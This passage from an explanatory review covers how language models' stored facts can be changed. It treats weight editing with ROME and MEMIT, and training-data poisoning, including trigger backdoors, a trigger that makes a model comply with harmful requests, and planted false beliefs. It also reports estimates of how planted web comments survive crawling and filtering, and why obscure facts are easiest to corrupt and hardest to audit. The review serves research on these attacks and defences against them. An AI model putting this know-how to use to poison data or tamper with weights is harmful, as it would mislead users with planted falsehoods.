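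How a model should treat a false statement in the prompt also depends on the task. A model summarising a document should report what it says, including its errors, but a model checking the document should not rely on it. *Task Matters* (2025) found that passages in the prompt still affected models' answers when they were told to use only stored knowledge, and that stored knowledge interfered when the task called only for the passage.

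Models may also resist new information where they most need it. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that text in the prompt moved answers less for facts that change over time or that people dispute. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted how far an answer would move better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata measured instability by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry and found instead that popularity predicted resistance and edits did not. But his questions mostly concerned facts that don't change, such as who directed a film, and the edits could have been to any part of the entry.

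A density map that covers changing facts would need to record when each document was written. There is an enormous amount of text about the winner of the World Cup, but much of it names a team that no longer holds the title.

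## Editing a fact directly in the weights

Knowledge editing corrects a fact permanently by changing a small part of a model's trained weights, whereas a correction in the prompt, such as the name of the new World Cup champion, lasts for only one conversation. Editing can also insert a falsehood. Outsiders can't edit the weights of a closed commercial model, but anyone can download an open one, change a fact and publish the result. Editing is also a convenient way to test the sparsity hypothesis, because a researcher can apply the same procedure to a famous fact and an obscure one.

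### Feed-forward layers as a memory

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass a representation of each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that this network works much like a lookup table. It multiplies the token's representation x by one matrix, applies a simple function f, and multiplies the result by a second matrix:

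output = f(x W_K) W_V

Each column of W_K is a key that responds to some pattern in the text. The matching row of W_V is a value, which the network adds to its output in proportion to the key's response. The paper conjectures that the value represents the tokens likely to follow the pattern.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats all the responses together as one key, k, and the second matrix, W, as a memory that turns the key into a value, v = Wk. For example, the key might represent the Space Needle, and the value would contain what the model has stored about it, including that it is in Seattle. Changing the fact then means changing W so that the same key produces a different value.

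### One edit with ROME

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) edits a fact directly in a model's weights. For example, someone could use it to make GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, place the Space Needle in Paris.

The first step is to find which layer to edit. Meng and colleagues run the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record the model's internal activity. They run it again with random noise added to the subject's name, which usually makes the model get the answer wrong. Then they repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring the original activity at one token and one layer, to see where this brings "Seattle" back. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the layer 15 activity at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward networks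 in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect at that token.

Next, the editor computes the key, k\*, by feeding the model "Space Needle" after each of 50 short random prefixes, reading the feed-forward responses at the last token of the name in the chosen layer, and averaging them. The average should represent the subject whatever words come before it.

The editor then uses gradient descent to find the value, a vector v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when v\* replaces the layer's normal output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the landmark as a tower. The weights stay fixed during this search.

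Finally, the editor changes W so that k\* produces v\*:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C records how keys vary in ordinary text, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia, and steers the change away from the existing memories. The update is "rank-one" because it multiplies a single column of numbers by a single row. For any other key k, the new output is

old output + s × (v\* − Wk\*), where s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

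For the Space Needle's own key, s is 1 and the layer produces exactly v\*. Ideally, s is close to zero for other subjects. Suppose, as a toy case, that the layer output just two scores, 4 for Seattle and 0 for Paris, and the edit changed them to 0 and 5. If a different context altered the key so that s fell to 0.4, and the old scores for that key were also 4 and 0, the new scores would be 2.4 for Seattle and 2 for Paris, so Seattle would win again.

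The formula has no term for how many documents support the old fact, so it sets the new value just as exactly for a famous subject as for an obscure one. But ROME alters only one layer, and the model's final representation is a sum of contributions from every layer. If training has stored a famous fact in several places, as Peng and colleagues suggest, the other layers may still push the output toward the old answer.

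The best layer to edit is uncertain too. In GPT-2 XL, edits generalised best in the middle layers that tracing had identified. However, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) cites other work in which the places tracing identified were not always the most effective to edit.

### MEMIT and in-context editing

ROME edits one fact at a time and works poorly when used repeatedly. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts together. MEMIT spreads each change over several layers (six in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J). In each layer, it finds the best overall fit to the new key-value pairs and an estimate of the existing ones, without forcing an exact match for any single fact. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time with MEMIT and 21.0% with ROME.

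In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt before the question and leaves the weights unchanged. The standard version, IKE, also adds worked examples. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes three kinds. "Copy" examples repeat a new fact, "update" examples apply a new fact to a reworded question, and "retain" examples show that a similar fact outside the edit should stay the same. The choice of examples can affect whether the edit works. In a case from *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an edit was meant to change the language of the animator Ivan Ivanov-Vano from Russian to French, but with IKE's fixed arrangement of examples, the model still answered "Russian".

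### What counts as a successful edit

Researchers use several measures to evaluate an edit because a model can repeat a new answer without changing much else. Reliability is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the exact prompt used in the edit. Generalisation is the share of reworded prompts that also produce the new answer. Locality is how often answers to unrelated questions stay the same, and a low score means the edit has damaged other facts. Reversion is how often the original answer comes back.

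Generalisation and reversion most directly measure whether a belief has changed, because a belief has to hold across rewordings and under challenge. Results also depend on how success is scored. Meng and colleagues report 100% reliability and 96.4% generalisation for ROME on false facts in GPT-2 XL, but they counted a success whenever the new answer became more probable than the original, even if a third answer was more probable than both.

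Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, required the new answer to appear in the text the model wrote. They edited Llama-2-7B-chat with false facts from CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, and then made the questions harder. The table gives the share of responses containing the new answer, then the share containing the original.

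| Question | ROME | MEMIT | In-context editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording of the edit | 99.9% / not measured | 99.9% / not measured | 99.7% / not measured |
| Reworded | 74.7% / 2.2% | 78.2% / 2.0% | 98.0% / 1.3% |
| Exact wording after a passage about the subject | 55.7% / 26.3% | 81.2% / 14.5% | 93.2% / 8.2% |
| After a user doubts the answer | 16.9% / 40.7% | 24.2% / 33.9% | 1.3% / 49.3% |

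The passages came from Wikipedia, and the researchers had removed the original answer from them. With ROME, the model still returned to the old answer about a quarter of the time, which suggests that the edit had suppressed the old fact without erasing it. The results for doubt are harder to interpret because one of the two challenges stated the original answer and included an apology accepting it, so the model may have copied the answer in some of the reversions.

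Ma and colleagues also had GPT-4 chat with a MEMIT-edited model about 50 successfully planted facts, raising each one through related topics. In 38% of the conversations, the model went back to its original answer. For example, one edit made Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*. When GPT-4 asked about his profession, the model said he was a biologist and gave confused answers about who had written the novel.

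### Popular facts resist rewording

Ma and colleagues then sorted the CounterFact edits by popularity, which they measured in three ways: monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, the subject's number of connections in Wikidata, and the number of two-step paths in Wikidata between the subject and the original answer. They call the last measure co-occurrence, but it counts those paths, not documents that mention both the subject and the answer.

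When a question used the exact wording of the edit, the success rate was high at every level of popularity and only slightly lower for popular facts. When the question was reworded, the rate fell much further for popular facts. With ROME, it was below average by about 14 percentage points when popularity was measured by page views, 21 by connections and 9 by paths. With MEMIT, the drops were about 11, 13 and 7 points.

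The sparsity hypothesis predicts this pattern, and the ROME formula suggests why it appears only after rewording. The exact prompt produces a key close to k\*, so the full change applies. A reworded prompt may apply only part of the change, and the model can then still give the old answer if it is strongly stored. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) supports the link between frequency and strength by proving that, in a simplified one-layer transformer and under certain conditions, the minimum strength of a stored fact grows in proportion to the number of times the fact appears in pretraining.

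The evidence for that link in Llama-2 is weaker. For most types of fact, popularity had a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.3 with whether the unedited model could recall the answer. The comparison also didn't match popular and obscure facts on the type of relation or the plausibility of the new answer. If the false answers for famous subjects were less plausible, that could explain some of the drop.

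Standard editing tests contain few facts about popular entities. Many of the entities in CounterFact and zsRE, another common test set, had Wikipedia pages with about 100 to 1,000 views a month. Pages for entities in two widely used sets of general questions more often had 10,000 to 100,000. Unedited Llama-2 also lacked many of the facts. It gave the original answer to only 57% of the CounterFact prompts, even with worked examples to show the format.

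According to the paper's main text, the unedited model assigned the replacement answer at least as high a probability as the original in 43% of zsRE cases. An appendix gives 36% for what appears to be the same comparison. For CounterFact, the main text gives 16% and the appendix 15%. By either zsRE figure, a large share of "successful" edits on that dataset did not overturn a preference for the original answer, so high scores on such tests are poor evidence that editing can replace firmly held beliefs.

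When researchers edit only facts that a model gets wrong, it is clear that the model didn't know them beforehand, but this tests correction rather than overwriting a true belief. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) took this approach and found that some methods did far worse than they had on older tests. In-context editing corrected more answers than methods that changed the weights.

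### Rare medical facts are harder to teach

Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, found a pattern that at first seems to contradict Ma and colleagues. They took facts from SNOMED CT, a database of clinical terms, and used entity linking to count how many abstracts in PubMed, the main index of medical research, mention both the subject and the object of each fact. Two of the models they tested were trained mainly on PubMed, so these counts measure fact frequency much more closely than page views do.

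They then edited true facts into the models. ROME's reliability was about the same at every frequency, but generalisation was lowest for the rarest facts.

| Abstracts mentioning both | ROME reliability | ROME generalisation | MEMIT generalisation | In-context generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 98.0% | 68.4% | 47.4% | 43.7% |
| 10 to 99 | 98.1% | 70.1% | 48.2% | 45.1% |
| 100 to 999 | 98.6% | 72.5% | 51.5% | 46.7% |
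| 1,000 or more | 98.7% | 72.5% | 50.0% | 48.8% |

The gap between ROME's scores on the rarest and most common facts is small, at about four points, but probably real. Although the most common group has only 210 facts, which gives a margin of error of about six points, ROME scores the same on the next group, which has 1,103.

The difference was larger when the researchers asked plain questions instead of using the edit prompts. Before editing, BioMedLM, a model trained on PubMed, was 23% less accurate in relative terms on the rarest facts than on the most common ones. After editing with ROME, it was still 16% less accurate on the rarest facts.

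Rarity may not be the main cause. About 90% of the facts with fewer than 10 abstracts were "one-to-many", meaning that the same subject and relation have several right answers. Such facts were less common in the higher-frequency groups. Hypertension, for instance, is associated with heart disease, stroke and kidney disease. If the answer key lists only heart disease, a model that correctly answers "stroke" gets no credit.

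Before editing, models were about equally accurate on facts with one right answer regardless of how often those facts appeared in PubMed, but their accuracy on facts with several valid answers rose with frequency. Among the rarest facts, BioMedLM's accuracy was 42% higher on those with one answer than on those with several before editing, and 16% higher after editing with ROME. Comparisons of rare and common facts should therefore also match them on the number of valid answers.

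### Overwriting a fact and adding one

The two studies are compatible because they edited models in opposite directions. Ma and colleagues replaced true answers with false ones, which contradicted what the model had learned in pretraining, while Yi and colleagues inserted true answers, which pretraining supported. In both cases, more training text would make the true answer more likely.

An invented example shows how one editing method could produce both results. Let ΔLL be the log-probability a model gives the true answer minus the log-probability it gives a planted falsehood. Suppose ΔLL starts at 6 for a famous fact and 1 for an obscure one, and an edit lowers it by 8 on the exact prompt and by 4 on a reworded one. On the exact prompt, ΔLL falls to −2 for the famous fact and −7 for the obscure one, so the model prefers the falsehood in both cases. On the reworded prompt, ΔLL falls to 2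 for the famous fact and −3 for the obscure one, so the model prefers the falsehood only for the obscure fact.

Now suppose the editor is teaching true facts, and before the edit the model prefers a wrong answer by 1 on a common fact and by 5 on a rare one. On the exact prompt, the edit succeeds for both, with a ΔLL of 7 for the common fact and 3 for the rare one. On the reworded prompt, it succeeds for the common fact, with a ΔLL of 3, but fails for the rare one, with a ΔLL of −1.

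A smaller test by Ma and colleagues suggests that the difficulty comes from displacing a stored answer, not from the new answer being false. They edited GPT-J with facts that had changed between 2021 and 2023, so the new answers were true and the old ones out of date. ROME succeeded every time on the exact wording but only 73.9% of the time on reworded questions, close to its 74.7% success rate with falsehoods in Llama-2. The old answer returned in 9.4% of cases.

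This explanation is still an inference, because the studies also used different models, subjects and measures of popularity. To test it directly, researchers could plant a falsehood about each fact and later restore the truth, measuring popularity with real document counts and comparing facts that have the same number of right answers.

### Frequency, confidence and plausibility

Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, tested whether a model's probabilities before an edit predict how well the edit will work. They applied four methods to three older models, using 2,000 false facts from CounterFact for each model. In all 12 combinations, answers that were less probable before the edit tended to be less probable after it. The correlation ranged from negligible (0.06, for ROME on GPT-J) to substantial (0.64, for MEMIT on GPT-2 Large).

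Ge and colleagues found no significant correlation between the probability of the original answer and edit success. This counts against the idea that strong beliefs resist editing, but they measured success on the edit prompt, where Ma and colleagues also found little effect of popularity. Testing with reworded questions might have given a different result.

The researchers also compared false claims at different levels of abstraction. Before editing, the models assigned a lower probability to the claim that a cat is a kind of plant than to the claim that a British Shorthair is a kind of dog. Someone editing a model to plant a falsehood may therefore gain more from choosing a believable replacement than from choosing a rare subject.

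Gottesman and colleagues used counts from their model's actual training text and found support for the sparsity hypothesis when they placed false answers in the prompt. They did not test changes to the weights.

The frequency of nearby words can also affect whether an edit holds. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) put a sentence containing a word related to the fact before the question. Edits succeeded 88.0% of the time when the related word was common and 72.7% when it was rare. The paper attributes this to rare words having fewer other associations and so a stronger effect on what the model recalls. A successful edit to an obscure fact could therefore still fail in a conversation that includes a related specialist term.

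Someone checking a downloaded model can use the exact wording of a suspected edit to detect the planted answer about equally well for famous and obscure facts, but they usually won't know that wording. With a famous fact, reworded questions and related passages may bring back the original answer, which contradicts the planted one. The model may have less stored knowledge that conflicts with a planted answer about an obscure subject, so consistent answers are weaker evidence that nobody has tampered with the fact.

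## How many false training documents it takes to change an answer

Someone who can't edit a model's weights may still be able to get false text into its training data. The number of false documents needed to change an answer depends on how much true text on the same subject is in the data, when the false documents appear during training and whether they are consistent with each other.

### The ratio model

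The simplest estimate assumes that a model gives each answer as often as it appears in the training text. If t documents state the true answer and f documents state the same false one, the probability of the false answer is

f / (t + f)

The table applies this ratio model to an obscure fact with 10 true documents and a famous one with 100,000.

| False documents | Chance of the false answer, 10 true documents | Chance of the false answer, 100,000 true documents |
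|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.01% |
| 250 | 96% | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 9% |
| 100,000 | 99.99% | 50% |

With 250 false documents, the log-probability difference ΔLL, which equals ln(t/f) here, would be about −3.2 for the obscure fact and 6.0 for the famous one. The model would assign a higher probability to the falsehood than to the truth for the obscure fact, and a much higher probability to the truth for the famous one.

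This is the intuition behind the sparsity hypothesis. It gives every document equal weight, regardless of when it appears in training or how plausible its claims are. Experiments show that timing and plausibility can matter more than the ratio.

### 250 documents with no competing text

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the training text. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

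The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

The ratio model is consistent with the finding that the amount of clean text made no difference. t counts only the documents that give a competing answer, and presumably no ordinary web page shows what else should follow the trigger phrase. If t is zero, the ratio model predicts success whatever the size of the corpus. It doesn't predict the failure with 100 documents, which suggests that a language model needs some minimum number of exposures to learn the behaviour.

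The figure of 250 is therefore a poor guide to how many documents it would take to change a model's answer about the capital of France. It is more relevant to facts that no training document states, although a false founding year may be easier or harder to learn than a habit of producing gibberish. The result also suggests that a larger corpus protects a fact only if some of the extra text states that fact.

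Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the number of planted examples largely determined the attack's success, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. In another experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further pretraining on clean text gradually weakened the effect. They did not test whether behaviour planted in pretraining survives post-training.

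### Planted beliefs after later training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether planted documents could instil false beliefs as well as triggered behaviours. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from planted documents. To instil beliefs, they planted conversations in which an assistant always favoured one side of a comparison. Fifty comparisons were factual, such as whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, and the assistant always gave the wrong answer. Another 50 compared products, such as two brands of printer.

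The researchers then trained the models on examples of good responses and on preferences between pairs of responses. After this training, the models still leaned towards the planted answers on new questions about the same comparisons. The 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas was slightly smaller than California and gave false areas for both states.

The amount of planted text was large, since 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million, or at least a million per comparison on average. The researchers did not count true documents, but 100 billion tokens of ordinary web text probably contain far fewer than a million tokens comparing the areas of Texas and California. There may therefore have been more planted text than true text, in which case the ratio model would also predict a shift. Zhang and colleagues tried smaller amounts only for a gibberish attack, which persisted through later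 training at 0.001% of tokens.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of smaller amounts of planted text on a model's beliefs about three pairs of companies, including Boeing and Airbus. The table shows how often a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the company that the planted text favoured.

| Planted share of tokens | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
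|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Raising the dose from 0.01% to 0.1% made almost no difference. Instruction tuning removed most of the effect. At the highest dose, the smallest model (65 million parameters) kept about 40% of the shift after tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

These results are less alarming than those of Zhang and colleagues, perhaps because Graf and colleagues used different data for later training. Neither experiment shows how hard it is to overturn a well-documented fact. In Graf and colleagues' test, models that hadn't been trained on the planted text had almost no preference between the companies, so the text had little existing preference to overcome. Even the lowest dose was about 520,000 tokens for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, far more than a few web pages.

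### Why late training can outweigh the ratio

The ratio model does much worse when a finished model trains on a concentrated set of false statements. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training eight models on text that included 1,000 false statements per targeted country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and compared the results with models trained on matching true statements. On direct tests, the models trained on false statements gave the planted capital a higher probability than the true one 95.8% to 100% of the time.

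Tian and Rizoiu did not count the true documents in the original training data. But if 100,000 documents named Paris as the capital, the ratio model would give Berlin a probability of only 1%.

The ratio model fails here because each new document changes a language model's weights according to how badly the model predicted it, rather than adding to a count of documents. A model that assigns a high probability to "Paris" assigns a very low one to "Berlin", so training on a document with "Berlin" as the answer causes a large adjustment.

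A toy calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and each false statement lowers ΔLL by 0.1 times the probability the model still gives the truth. ΔLL starts at ln 100,000, or about 11.5, for the famous fact and at ln 10, or about 2.3, for the obscure one. Bringing ΔLL to zero would then take about 125 false statements for the famous fact and about 32 for the obscure one. The famous fact has 10,000 times as many true documents but needs only about four times as many false statements. Scarcity still helps the manipulator, but much less than the ratio model predicts.

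True statements in the same late stage would raise ΔLL again. In the toy calculation, the probability of the false answer then settles at its share of the statements the model is currently training on, so the ratio model still works, but only for recent text.

The experiment by Churina and colleagues roughly matches this prediction. When 10% of the statements in continued pretraining were false, their models gave the planted answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. Typically 25% to 35% of responses matched neither the planted answer nor the correct one. If those responses are excluded, the planted answer's share was roughly 10%, a little over 40% and around 80% at the three levels.

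If the original pretraining text had counted as much as the new training text, training on half-false data should have had almost no effect on facts such as the capital of France. The full dataset averaged only about 700 passages per fact, far fewer than the number of web pages that name Paris as the capital.

The answers also tended to switch abruptly after long periods of little change. A steady fall in ΔLL could produce this pattern for a single fact, because the preferred answer changes only when ΔLL crosses zero. Churina and colleagues suggest instead that the false association stays latent until exposure passes a threshold.

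Concentration helps as well, because a thousand false statements in a short training run can build on each other before the model forgets them.

### Changed answers and changed decisions

Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether the planted capitals affected decisions in a game. A fixed program chose a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities. After false training, the program chose the planted capital on 2.7% to 21.3% of boards, compared with 0.3% to 6.9% after true training.

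A model could therefore almost always prefer "Berlin" when completing a sentence about the capital of France and still give answers that led the program to Paris. Conversely, with 500 false statements per fact, two small models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but some of their decisions about those countries moved towards the planted city.

Later training on unrelated text did not remove the false answers. In one experiment, another 2,048 training updates on data that excluded the targeted countries increased the number of prompts that produced the planted city from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true statements restored the direct answers, with models preferring the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons. But where the false statements had replaced true ones, game accuracy after this correction was 10.8%, slightly below chance. Models that received the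 same correction but no false training scored 88.4%.

A falsehood can also outlast the details that came with it. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson, but the police had reported legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 faced charges over deliberately lit fires.

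The training text contained 100 passages based on the posts. After training on this text, 15 of 36 answers about the fires included the claim that people had been arrested for arson, compared with one of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of those 15 gave the number 183, so an auditor who searched for that number would have missed the other eight false answers.

### Thousands of documents for a more lasting belief

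Slocum and colleagues used stricter tests of belief and found that implanting a false claim took more text. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 synthetic documents about a false claim. Implanting the claim typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 million to 5 million tokens.

After training on 10,000 documents, the model usually gave the false answer when asked directly about the more plausible claims. For claims that contradicted basic science or history, adding more documents continued to make false answers more common. Repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using new ones for plausible claims. For one very implausible claim, using 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, with the same amount of training, lowered the rate of false answers from 80% to 50%.

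The number of false documents needed depends on how deeply the claim has to be implanted and on what the model had already learned, so these figures are not minimums for every fact or model. Slocum and colleagues implanted detailed stories with supporting background, whereas Tian and Rizoiu changed single answers with short statements.

Some implanted claims were about events after the model's original training ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. No earlier training text could contradict these claims, so the ratio model predicts they would be easy to implant. They did take hold well, but the unedited model often favoured the false version already, because the true events were surprising. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the claims took hold because no text contradicted them or because they were plausible.

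How credible the cited sources seemed made little difference. Models learned the false claims about equally well when the researchers revised the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday wording weakened the effect somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

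Consistency between documents mattered much more than realism. Documents that supported the same account of the false claim, even if they looked obviously artificial, worked better than ones that contradicted it in places. Greater variety among the documents had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions, but it made the model apply the claim more widely in related tasks.

### Scattered errors and coherent ones

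Agreement between false documents matters even under the ratio model. Suppose 10 documents give the true founding year of a company and 20 give a wrong one. If the 20 errors name 20 different years, the true year still appears ten times as often as any other. If they all name 1985, that year appears twice as often as the true one. A coordinated campaign can repeat the same error, whereas honest mistakes are likely to be scattered.

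Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models favour the truth beyond this counting effect. He trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in another.

Many studies compare the correct answer with only one wrong answer, as ΔLL does, which can make a model appear to prefer the truth. If a model gives the right answer 50% probability and each of ten wrong answers 5%, the right answer is more probable than each wrong one, but the model is still wrong half the time. Krestnikov therefore compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions his error generator could produce. A model that only matched frequencies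 would score 50%.

Against random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of this probability. Against the coherent false rule, it gave the correct solution 48.8%, slightly under half because the false solutions were shorter. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave the correct solution 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against the coherent rule. On the original set of problems, models smaller than 86 million parameters showed no preference for the truth.

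When random errors outnumbered correct solutions four to one, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the truth 36.1%, more than the 20% that the ratio model predicts. Frequency dominated when the errors followed a coherent rule. With 80% of the solutions following the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

The effect is modest, and its cause is unclear. Krestnikov first argued that models favour the truth because it is easier to compress than a complicated set of errors, but he withdrew the main experimental evidence for this in a revised version. Models also slightly favoured the truth over one coherent false rule, for reasons he could not explain.

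Founding years also differ from mathematics because no general rule gives the right year. A test on Wikipedia paragraphs used material closer to ordinary facts. When every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", models preferred the original paragraph in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they did not favour the truth over a consistent substitution.

Models might also learn to recognise unreliable pages if false statements tend to occur together. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that they do in news articles. About 2.1% of the event descriptions it analysed were labelled certainly false, and two from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. However, such labels usually mark events that an article presents as not having happened, so they are only a rough stand-in for misinformation. An article with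 a single false detail would also give a model few other errors to learn from.

### Whether planted text reaches the training data

Most of these experiments put false text directly into the training set. For text on the open web to get there, a crawler has to collect the page, and the developer's software has to extract the text and keep it. Graf and colleagues introduced HALFLIFE, a method for estimating the chance that planted text gets through all these stages. They applied it to public comments on web pages, using simulations to avoid posting on real sites.

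They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages in a sample from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. When they replaced existing comments with planted text in copies of these pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text. They then applied filters from the preparation of Dolma 3, an open training dataset. These check such things as length, repetition, language and writing quality, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed. The overall estimate is

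0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13% of attempts on randomly chosen pages. That is a small share, but 0.13% of Common Crawl would still be more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of the total. Reaching that level would require an attempt on every page in the archive. For 250 documents to survive, someone would need to try roughly 190,000 pages.

The estimate could be too high. In the researchers' breakdown of comment platforms, only about 23% of the pages with comments allowed posting without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the overall figure to about 0.03%. Some sites also have protections against automated posts, which an archived page does not show. Other developers may use stricter or looser filters.

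Pages with planted comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time, not much less than the 7.2% for pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise false comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but the revised comments did not survive significantly more often. Advertisements were not a practical way to plant false text because the crawlers almost never saved it.

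Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. In a test of this step, false claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, while planted gibberish survived in only 1.2%. Rewriting would remove most of the text used in an attack like the one that needed 250 documents, but it would leave many ordinary false claims. None of these steps checks whether a claim is true, so a false founding year for Lattice might be about as likely to get through as one for Nvidia, but far fewer documents would give the right year for Lattice.

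## Rare and well-known topics compared under false training

Most experiments with false training documents have used either well-known facts or invented ones, so they cannot show whether obscure facts change more easily. Peng and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of false samples about famous and obscure topics. Their experiment is the most direct test of the sparsity hypothesis, but it has several weaknesses.

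### Ten pairs of topics

The researchers paired ten famous topics with obscure ones from the same field, such as Nvidia with Lattice. They collected Wikipedia pages, articles and reports about each topic and changed one date, place or name in the same way every time. For Nvidia, they altered the founding year, moved the headquarters from Santa Clara to Sacramento, or replaced co-founder Jensen Huang with Lisa Su, who runs its rival AMD. They then polished, shortened or expanded the altered texts to get more versions, and turned these into questions and answers.

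They fine-tuned models on these samples with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. They then asked each model repeatedly about the altered detail and measured how much its error rate had risen.

The error increases given at the outset, 34.9 percentage points on famous topics and 53.6 on obscure ones, are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after 200 false samples. Obscure topics needed about 40% fewer samples for the same damage, or about 120 where a famous topic needed 200. That difference is much smaller than the ratio model predicts. There is probably hundreds of times as much training text about Nvidia as about Lattice, and under that model the number of false samples needed would differ by a similar factor.

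The false training barely lowered scores on general tests. Training on 250 false samples about famous topics lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 68.3 to 67.1. Across five benchmarks and two model sizes, no score fell by more than 1.6 points, while errors on the altered details rose by more than 17 points in the larger model and 23 in the smaller one. Tian and Rizoiu found something similar when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model to give a false capital for Spain. Its MMLU score fell from 77.4% to 73.0%, but training on matching true statements lowered it to 73.3%, so nearly all of the loss came from the extra training rather than the falsehood.

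People also had trouble spotting the altered details. In a test by Peng and colleagues, 200 participants distinguished real facts from altered ones with an average accuracy of 44%, and they were about 20% more accurate on famous topics. A reviewer checking training data by eye would therefore be least accurate on rare topics, where false samples did the most damage.

### Dilution, model size and pruning

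A manipulator's documents would normally make up a small part of a training set. To imitate this, Peng and colleagues mixed each false sample with 49 or 99 samples of clean Wikipedia text. This dilution reduced the damage, though they describe their results as robust to it. Errors still rose more on obscure topics than on famous ones. With 99 clean samples for each false one, errors rose by less than 20 points on famous topics and less than 35 on obscure ones, even with 250 false samples.

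The clean text covered general subjects, and presumably little of it gave the true founding year of Nvidia or Lattice. The test therefore shows that unrelated text somewhat weakens the effect of a falsehood, but not how much the same amount of text would help if it stated the true fact.

Errors rose less in larger models, especially on obscure topics. With 200 samples, the increase on famous topics was 37.2% greater in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters than in models of about 70 billion. On obscure topics, it was 63.6% greater.

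Developers often shrink models to make them cheaper to run. Pruning removes parts of a trained model, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. False training increased errors more in the shrunken models than in the originals. The increase was 17.6% larger on famous topics and 25.5% larger on obscure ones. On obscure topics, it took about 30% fewer false samples to do the same damage to Minitron-8B as to the 15-billion-parameter model it was cut down from. The researchers found the same pattern when they simply removed a block of layers from Qwen2-72B.

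### Redundant storage and dense associations

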